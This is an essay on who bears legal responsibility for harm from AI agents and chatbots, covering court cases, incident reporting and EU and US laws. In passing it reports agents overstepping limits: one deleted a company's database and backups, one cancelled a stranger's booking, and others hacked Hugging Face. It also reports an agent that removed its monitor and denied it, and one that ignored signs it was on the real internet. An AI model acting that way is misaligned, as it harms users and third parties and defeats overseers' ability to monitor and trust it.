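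A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, so if a duty to report immediately begins at discovery, a company that rarely checks its records will seldom be late. Anthropic and OpenAI both found their oldest incidents by reviewing past tests, which was to their credit, and both received public rebukes for what they found. The rebukes were reasonable, but a regulator that punished only late reports would give other companies a reason not to look. Requiring companies to monitor tests as they run would avoid this problem and be more likely to stop the harm.

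The Force did not say what taking responsibility means in law, and existing law may not settle it. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Members of Congress have introduced or drafted bills in response. Weil describes a gap in legal liability, but it isn't hard to name the company that should have taken more care in the four incidents above.

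### When a customer is using the agent

Responsibility is easier to assign in these incidents than in most because a laboratory test has no outside user, so nobody can argue that a user should have read the warnings, chosen a safer setting or checked the result. Such cases don't show that developers are always the ones who should have prevented the harm.

Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a data loss reported in May. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 tried to resolve a technical error and deleted a company's live database and its backups. The company was using the agent for its own work and lost its own data. The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle" it had been given. Such an admission does not restore the data, though it may help engineers find the fault.

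Here the customer could have limited the harm by letting the agent work on a copy of the database, or by keeping a backup the agent could not reach, which would also have protected it against fire, theft and employee mistakes. But it could not realistically have stepped in during the nine seconds the deletion took. The model's developer and whoever built the coding agent around it could have made the agent stop and ask before destroying anything, or trained it not to guess when it met an error.

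In Calabresi's terms, the customer was probably the cheapest avoider of a total loss, and the developers were probably the cheapest avoiders of the deletion itself, so it is reasonable to expect precautions from both. The customer's duty is easier to defend than the letting agency clerk's because the business that could take the precaution would also suffer without it, at least if the database held nobody else's records.

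In a smaller case from August, the victim was not the user. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found that it could cancel other people's reservations and removed a stranger from the list. The man had asked for something harmless and could hardly have foreseen this. He might have been more careful, though, because the assistant had already used a flaw in the same system to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. If he knew about that, he had some warning, unlike the stranger, of how it might carry out his next request.

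### What the companies' own reports can show

Most of what the public knows about the laboratory incidents comes from the companies responsible, because only they have the records, including what their models wrote while working through a task. Their reports are most believable where they are embarrassing, as when OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen warning signs in May. In September, Anthropic re-examined several earlier incidents and concluded that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. It judged these cases more serious than the behaviour it had described before. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion from the damage alone.

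Companies also decide which incidents to leave out of their reports. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a disused German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already described, and that there was no clear standard for what to report, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The lack of a standard is a fair explanation, but it also means readers can't treat a company's list of incidents as complete. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover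 such events.

In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the agents' unusual activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. The accounts are compatible. OpenAI's later timeline puts its own alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Although the July statement was accurate, someone who read nothing else might have thought that OpenAI's safeguards had worked better than they did.

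Claims about what would have prevented an incident need more caution than claims about what happened. OpenAI estimates that its public safeguards can make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, but it designed that measurement after the breach. It also improved some of its monitoring with hindsight, so catching the July behaviour is weak evidence that the monitors would catch something new. The October incidents also showed that monitoring stops working if an agent removes the monitor.

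These reports also can't show which company is the safest. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about their failures, but a company that published nothing might have had fewer incidents or might have looked for them less carefully. The reports rarely give the number of comparable tests in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is broader. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. But it too can include only cases that somebody noticed and documented.

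Outsiders can fill some of the gaps if they have access or authority. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of the Hugging Face breach, while METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. In the US Congress, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone had kept network logs of its earlier tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The letter repeated a question from August that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed. A company can describe its model's behaviour at length without saying who was responsible for reviewing the logs, and Thompson would have wanted that decided before the tests began.

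## How courts have divided fault

When people sue over harm from AI, the company often replies that the user should have been more careful. Air Canada told a tribunal that a passenger could have found the right information elsewhere on its website, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Google told a court that people could check its AI summaries by following the links, and the court rejected that argument in a preliminary ruling. Tesla told a jury that it was not to blame for a distracted driver, and the jury partly agreed. OpenAI has answered a suit over a teenager's death partly by arguing that he misused ChatGPT, but no court has yet ruled on that argument.

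### Tesla and the distracted driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but needs the driver's full attention. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Neither was using Autopilot, so they were affected third parties.

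In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It found that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make the driver's inattention possible, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports. The jurors therefore agreed with Tesla that the driver was mainly to blame, but rejected its claim that this cleared the company. By Thompson's standard, Tesla had to predict only that some drivers would stop paying attention, not that McGee would drop his phone.

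In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own percentage of the compensation. The jury also held Tesla alone liable for punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The table shows the full loss, calculated from Tesla's share of the compensation.

| | Full loss (calculated) | What Tesla owed |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides' estate | $59m | $19.5m |
| Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo | $70m | $23.1m |
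| Total compensation | $129m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | – | $200m |
| Total | – | $242.6m |

The jury put a third of the fault on Tesla, but the company owed almost twice the value of the whole loss, mainly because of punitive damages. If the jury had put only 20% of the fault on Tesla and awarded the same punitive damages, the company would still have owed about $226 million.

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

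Tesla has appealed, and the size of the punitive award is part of the dispute. According to Particle News' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*, Tesla says a pretrial agreement could limit punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs dispute this reading. A limit of three times the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million, too high to reduce the punitive award.

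The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when a coalition led by the main American business lobby filed a brief in support of Tesla (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)). The coalition objects to any legal duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. Companies need to know in advance what the law requires, and a jury verdict six years after a crash comes too late. But if companies only had to match their competitors, no car maker or AI developer would be liable for leaving out a safeguard that its whole industry had left out.

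### How percentages become payments

Florida's rule is called several liability. Under the main alternative, joint and several liability, an injured person can collect full compensation from any one of the parties at fault, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares.

The difference matters most when one party can't pay. Suppose the rejected applicant from the earlier example sues over the invented debt. A jury values the loss at $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the letting agency, 30% to the software firm and 10% to the applicant, who ignored a letter asking about the debt. The agency then goes bankrupt.

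| Rule | Software firm pays | Applicant goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its own share | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| One party can owe everything except the victim's share | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| The others split the bankrupt party's share in proportion to their fault | $75,000 | $25,000 |

Under several liability, the software firm doesn't pay for the agency's carelessness, but an applicant who was 10% at fault bears 70% of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the applicant bears only 10%, and the firm pays the other 90% even though it was 30% at fault. That seems harsh, though the firm chose its customer and the applicant didn't. A firm that knows it might have to pay for the agency's mistakes also has a reason to ask whether the agency is insured and trains its clerks.

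Many American states mix these rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income, but makes each defendant pay only its own share for losses such as grief. Some states make a defendant pay other defendants' shares only if its own share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50%. A company can therefore owe much more in one state than in another for the same verdict. Under full joint and several liability, the plaintiffs in the Tesla case could also have sought McGee's 67% share from the company, about $86 million more, minus some credit for what he had already paid them.

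Fault percentages are a poor guide to how much each party should do to prevent future accidents. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault after comparing what he and Tesla had done in one crash. McGee could have prevented that crash by leaving his phone on the floor, but a change to Autopilot could protect people from thousands of distracted drivers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because it did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used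 "misleading words".

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that requires the injured party to have reasonably relied on false or misleading information.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

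Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer, which included a link to the page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. This is persuasive when the same company provides both, because the company is in a much better position than a customer to notice when two parts of its website disagree.

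Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so Rivers never had to decide whether they would have protected it. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which was C$650.88 in damages plus interest and the tribunal's fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

The decision was widely reported, but it has little legal weight, and other courts do not have to follow it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt used the chatbot shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Rivers found that the company had not taken reasonable care, but did not have to say how much testing would have been enough. A careful airline whose chatbot still gives a false answer once in ten thousand conversations could argue that it was not negligent.

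The decision also placed the whole loss on the deployer. Nobody brought whoever had built the chatbot into the case, so Rivers did not have to divide the fault between them and Air Canada. Air Canada might have had a claim against a supplier, but that would have depended on their contract and would not have involved the passenger.

### Google's AI summaries

A German publishing house discovered in January 2026 that Google was linking it to fraud. When someone typed the name of its online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary above the search results then began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. Google's AI had confused it with other companies. One of the cited sources, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

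On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. The judgment, LG München I (2026), addresses the defence that users can check for themselves. Google had argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary comes from other people's websites and know not to trust AI blindly.

The judges accepted that users might be able to check the summary, but held that this does not usually free anyone from liability for a false statement. German courts already take this approach to newspaper headlines, because many people read the front page and never buy the paper. The summary made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page.

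That last point applies well beyond search, because a company that sells any product as a way to save effort is in a weak position to argue that users should have made that effort.

Google also argued that it was only a search engine and should have to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because none of the linked websites had connected the publisher with the other firms. Google's AI had made that connection, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google could also have compared the summary with its sources. The judges reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publisher might have no effective protection, since it could not sue the websites for a statement they had never made. This closed a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, although he would have asked whether Google had enough control to be fairly held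 responsible.

The judges did not divide fault or award damages. German law allows a court to issue this kind of order against whoever causes an unlawful interference, even if they were not at fault. Google could have to pay up to €250,000 each time it repeats the forbidden claims. Google had pointed out that its summaries had since changed, but the judges replied that the false ones might return. This is the only one of the four cases in which a court has ordered a company to prevent future harm, and the order covers only particular statements about two companies, the publisher and its subsidiary.

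The ruling leaves open how much Google must do before anyone complains. The judges thought a duty to check might begin only with a warning, but they did not need to decide because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. Google first replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that the company was set to appeal.

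A court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling on 24 September, in a case described in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). AI Mode, which writes longer answers in Google's search, had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He complained twice, and Google refused to act. The judges found that Google could have discovered the mistake simply by putting his objections to its own AI. They issued their order less than four weeks after he learned of the false answer, which is very fast for a court.

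A Berlin court had taken a different view on 1 June, in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company complained that AI summaries named cheap imitations of its scents, and the judges found that Google merely provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, prefers this approach and warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own could lead companies to block too much. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin judges had to decide whether Google had used a trademark in its own advertising, not whether it had spread a falsehood. The perfume company had also chosen not to argue that Google had failed to act after a warning, an important issue in the Aachen case.

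### The suit over Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. These claims have not yet gone to trial.

The parents claim both strict product liability and negligence, and under each they allege a defective design and a failure to warn. In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The parents do not have to prove carelessness for the strict liability claims, but they must show that the defect contributed to their son's death.

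A design claim is stronger if the company could have chosen a safer design. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day the teen's parents sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and helps people reach emergency services.

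OpenAI replied to the suit in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the teenager had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had misused the product. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards.

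The referrals could support either side. They are evidence that OpenAI had built in a safeguard and that it worked as designed. But a jury might also ask why the system continued the conversations after referring a teenager to help so many times.

Lawyers use "misuse" more broadly than this report does, to mean any use of a product that its maker did not intend. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would find it hard to show this, because it had rules and safeguards for this very situation. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation, since a jury may assign part of the fault to the person who died. Causation is a more serious obstacle for the parents. A jury would have to judge what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or alerted someone, which cannot be determined from the transcripts.

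The case is still far from a verdict. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's courts and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)), but that decision did not address fault.

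OpenAI uses a different defence when a user has harmed someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The success of that defence may depend on what the user typed and what OpenAI's systems had flagged. Better monitoring could therefore prevent harm and make it harder for a company to claim it did not know of a danger.

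### What warnings and terms of use can do

Terms of use are contracts, so they normally bind only the people who accept them. Benavides, Angulo, the German publisher and the doctor had not agreed to bear the risk of the products that harmed them. OpenAI's cap on what it will pay a user would likewise not limit a claim by the rejected tenant.

Even a user's agreement may not be enforceable. In California, a minor can generally withdraw from a contract, which weakens any defence based on Adam Raine's acceptance of OpenAI's terms. His parents are also suing partly for their own loss. For adults, courts consider whether the terms were fair and the company made them clear. Moffatt might have faced these questions if Air Canada had produced its contract.

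A warning can matter even without a contract, because it affects what a reasonable person would do. McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road, and the jury put most of the fault on him. If the German summary had carried a prominent warning, Google would have had a better argument that readers should check the summary. But the publisher could still have lost customers, since some readers would have believed the false accusation anyway.

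A warning protects a company least when the company could have removed the danger. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars, generally favors a reasonable safer design over a warning about the remaining danger. A warning can even help the injured party by proving that the company foresaw the problem. An injured party could make similar use of Anthropic's test, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. After those results, a developer would struggle to argue that asking for permission was an adequate safeguard when an automated check was available.

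### What settlements hide and why agents rarely reach court

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the Tesla trial, so he did not have to pay the roughly $86 million for his share of the fault. The amount a driver pays in a settlement usually depends on his insurance and savings as well as his fault. Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury later awarded. If it had accepted, no jury would have found it 33% at fault, and it would probably have admitted nothing. Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family similarly left no civil verdict on the company's share of the fault.

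A settlement can pay a family years sooner and spare them a trial. But it can also keep documents about what the company knew from other victims, regulators and competitors who might have the same flaw in their own products. The cases that reach a verdict are also a biased sample, because companies have good reason to settle the ones they expect to lose. Tesla may therefore have been at fault in some earlier crashes, even though Electrek calls the Benavides verdict the first major win for plaintiffs in a death case involving Autopilot.

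Few rulings concern AI agents, mainly because the agents are new and courts are slow. The Tesla case took more than six years from crash to verdict. At that pace, a case about something an agent did in the summer of 2026 would reach a jury verdict in late 2032. Many losses will never lead to a verdict. Liability caps can make a business customer's claim too small to pursue, and most disputes with individual ChatGPT users go to arbitrators, who often keep their decisions private. Most of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents affected in 2026 suffered only small direct losses, which would hardly justify years of litigation.

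Public authorities have fewer of these problems. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI that shared large passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state is not bound by a user's agreement to arbitrate, and it can sue even when each person's loss is small. But it too must usually point to something the company has already done. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could easily sue to stop an AI disaster before it happened.

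## What laws in force require of developers, deployers and users

Courts mostly act after a harm, but legislators can assign duties before one happens. The European Union's AI Act gives developers and deployers separate lists of duties, although the longest will not apply until December 2027 or later. New EU rules on defective products make it easier to claim compensation for some harm done by software. California and Colorado have passed narrower laws. For many everyday harms, regulators and courts still rely on laws much older than AI agents.

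### Separate duties for providers and deployers

In the tenant-screening example, the software firm is the assistant's "provider" under the AI Act, and the letting agency is its deployer. Both would have the most duties if the assistant were a "high-risk" system. That category includes AI for hiring, education, policing and credit checks, as well as AI that keeps regulated products such as lifts safe. An assistant that judges whether applicants are likely to pay their debts would probably count, although the Act does not list tenant screening by name.

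Most of a provider's duties come before the sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a provider must meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality-management system, put its product through a formal assessment, register it and correct faults that appear later. The technical requirements include data quality, accuracy and security. The software firm would have to state the assistant's accuracy in the instructions and design the assistant so that a person can supervise it.

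The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, which apply where people use the system. The agency would have to follow the provider's instructions, choose supervisors with "the necessary competence, training and authority", monitor the assistant and keep its logs for at least six months. If the assistant seemed dangerous even when used as instructed, the agency would have to stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. It would also have to tell applicants that AI was involved, so the rejected tenant would know to raise this in a complaint.

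The clerk has no separate duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employees who work under an organisation's instructions and control are not deployers themselves. People who use AI for private purposes are not deployers either, so the Act doesn't require them to check anything.

This is fairer than making the clerk the safeguard, but it relies heavily on human supervision. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, such supervision failed most of the time. A letting agency could train its clerks and give them authority to overrule the assistant, yet still catch few invented debts unless it also measured how many they missed.

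### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. A letting agency that set up a general-purpose chatbot to grade applicants' creditworthiness would probably meet the last condition, and could do so without realising that it had taken on these duties.

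The agency chose the risky use, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible. But it knows very little about the chatbot's weaknesses. The Act therefore requires the original provider to supply technical documents, describe known limits and failures, and give the new provider access for testing.

The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's terms for private users already forbid them to use output about a person for decisions on housing, jobs or credit, and similar wording might be enough. The agency would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needed to meet them. It would probably have to stop using the system, which seems right for a business that cannot test it.

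### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the main dates after that change.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
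| Support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Manage large-scale risks from the most advanced models | Providers of those models | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Prevent AI from making sexual images of people without consent | Mainly providers | 2 December 2026 |
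| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit checks | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Most high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The software firm could therefore avoid the new duties for a while by launching its assistant in November 2027. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long. But firms and regulators will probably argue over whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

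Other laws fill part of the gap in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that agent providers must follow alongside the AI Act, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which already requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. This includes taking reasonable steps to avoid recording that someone owes a debt that doesn't exist.

The European Union has weakened employers' duty to train staff in AI. Employers once had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union said the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for small businesses. An employer that offers a reasonable course can now comply even if staff learn little from it.

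The newest ban divides responsibility between providers and deployers more clearly than most of the Act. It covers AI that creates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to create such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training or output filters. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. If an advertising agency asks for a picture of a model in a coat and the system generates a realistic nude image of her, the agency has not broken this ban, but the provider may have.

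This is a legal duty to supply built-in safeguards against both misuse and unintended behaviour. Such a duty is easier to write for intimate images than for errors in general, because an intimate image, unlike an invented debt, can usually be recognised without knowing the user's situation.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Act also requires companies that train general-purpose models to document certain information for the firms that build on those models. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. A firm that builds on a model can report the model's provider to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, through a dedicated channel.

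These rules also apply to AI agents, although the Act doesn't treat them as a separate category. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can help determine whether it counts as one of the most advanced models. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. For now, the Act gives a large developer duties concerning an agent that might escape its control, but gives the software firm few duties concerning an agent's ordinary mistakes.

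### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, provides compensation for victims of some kinds of harm, which the AI Act itself does not. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must write its rules into their own law. Liability is strict, and software counts as a product, except for free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

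Suppose a company sells a heating controller that uses AI to learn a household's habits. In January, a faulty update makes it switch off the heating while the family is away. The pipes freeze and burst, and repairs cost €20,000.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably appeared after the product went on the market. That defence fails here because the company controlled the update. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and it can also be liable for failing to supply one needed for safety.

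Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Matthias thought it unfair to blame manufacturers for what a learning machine does later, but the directive can make them pay compensation even when they are not at fault. A company still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the product, but not merely because it didn't look for the defect itself.

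The family would normally have to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is difficult for people who cannot inspect the software, so the directive makes it easier. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records, such as its tests of the update. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the controller was defective. The court also presumes this if the controller obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.

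The records may still be too technical for the family to prove its case. If proving the defect, the causal link or both is excessively difficult, the court must presume what the family cannot prove, provided the family shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They give developers a reason to keep good test records, because a company without such records will find it harder to show that its product was safe.

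Under the directive, the company still owes the family the full amount if someone else contributed to the harm, such as an electrician who installed a sensor badly. But a court may reduce the compensation if the family was partly at fault, for example because they ignored three alarms on their phones. A developer that supplied a defective AI model for the controller can also be liable for the whole loss, so the family does not have to work out how to divide it. OpenAI's terms try to limit what it owes for other losses, but no company can use its terms to limit what it owes under the directive.

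However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, and only individuals can claim. The rejected applicant therefore cannot claim under it for the lost flat, nor can a company whose agent deletes its business database.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims claim for some of these losses. They would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant must now rely on ordinary national negligence law, usually without the help the heating customer receives.

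### California and Colorado

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), it prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm. If the tenant-screening assistant had invented the debt in Los Angeles, neither the software firm nor the agency could defend itself by arguing that the assistant acted autonomously.

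AB 316 rules out one version of the responsibility gap by preventing the software firm and the agency from defending themselves by blaming the machine, but it doesn't make either of them liable. The applicant must still prove a legal claim, such as negligence. The software firm can still argue that it could not have foreseen the error, that something else caused the loss, or that the agency was more at fault.

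SB 53, another Californian law that took effect the same day, aims to prevent harm. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

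Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so an incident like the Medicare breach would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI might have had to report the agent that removed its monitor and denied doing so, depending on how serious a danger that revealed.

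Under SB 53, companies send their reports to the state of California, so the law would not have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies with the most duties. The law may work better through the public promises it forces companies to make than through fines, because employees, journalists and the attorney general can check those promises against what the companies do.

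Colorado's 2026 law, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a replacement for the state's earlier AI Act, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This rule applies to claims under Colorado's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that automated technology has materially influenced.

The rule would not help an applicant if the assistant could have invented the same debt for anyone, because that is not discrimination. It might help if the assistant invented debts more often for people with foreign names. The software firm would deserve a large share of the blame if it had never tested for this difference, and the agency's share would be larger if it had ignored complaints. Elsewhere, developers may already face discrimination claims. PYMNTS reports that a case is pending against the software company Workday.

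### An order the customer never made

Many losses from AI agents will be much smaller than those these laws seem to be written for. Suppose an online photo-printing shop uses a customer-service agent that a software firm built on an AI company's model. A customer asks for a €12 reprint, but the agent orders 100 albums and charges €1,200 to her saved card.

In the EU, the AI Act barely applies to this case. The shop's agent is not high-risk, so the main duty under it falls on the software firm, which must make sure the customer knows she is dealing with AI. The Product Liability Directive does not apply because she has lost only money. Older consumer law protects her much better. An online order binds a consumer only if she has explicitly accepted an obligation to pay, so she owes nothing for the albums. If she promptly reports the payment as unauthorised, her bank must normally refund it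 by the end of the next business day.

In California, AB 316 would stop the shop from arguing that the agent had acted on its own. The shop could still claim that her message was ambiguous, but it would probably have to return the $1,200 (in the American version) because it took the money without her agreement. She could also dispute the charge with her credit-card company. A negligence claim against the software firm would be harder, because American courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses to someone with no contract or other special relationship with the defendant. SB 53 would not apply, because the overcharge is far from catastrophic.

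AB 316 changes little in this case. Air Canada's defeat suggests that a shop would struggle to deny responsibility for its agent's actions even without such a law. The shop may be able to recover its loss from the software firm under their contract, but that contract does not bind the customer. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that courts may also scrutinise a company's attempts to disclaim responsibility for an agent it controlled in practice.

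If the agent had also deleted the customer's only copies of her wedding photographs, the EU's Product Liability Directive could apply, because it covers the loss of data not used for work. The software firm would be strictly liable if the agent was defective, and so would the AI company if its model was the defective part. The shop might also count as a manufacturer if it presented the agent as its own product. The customer could therefore claim against more companies for the photographs than for the money.

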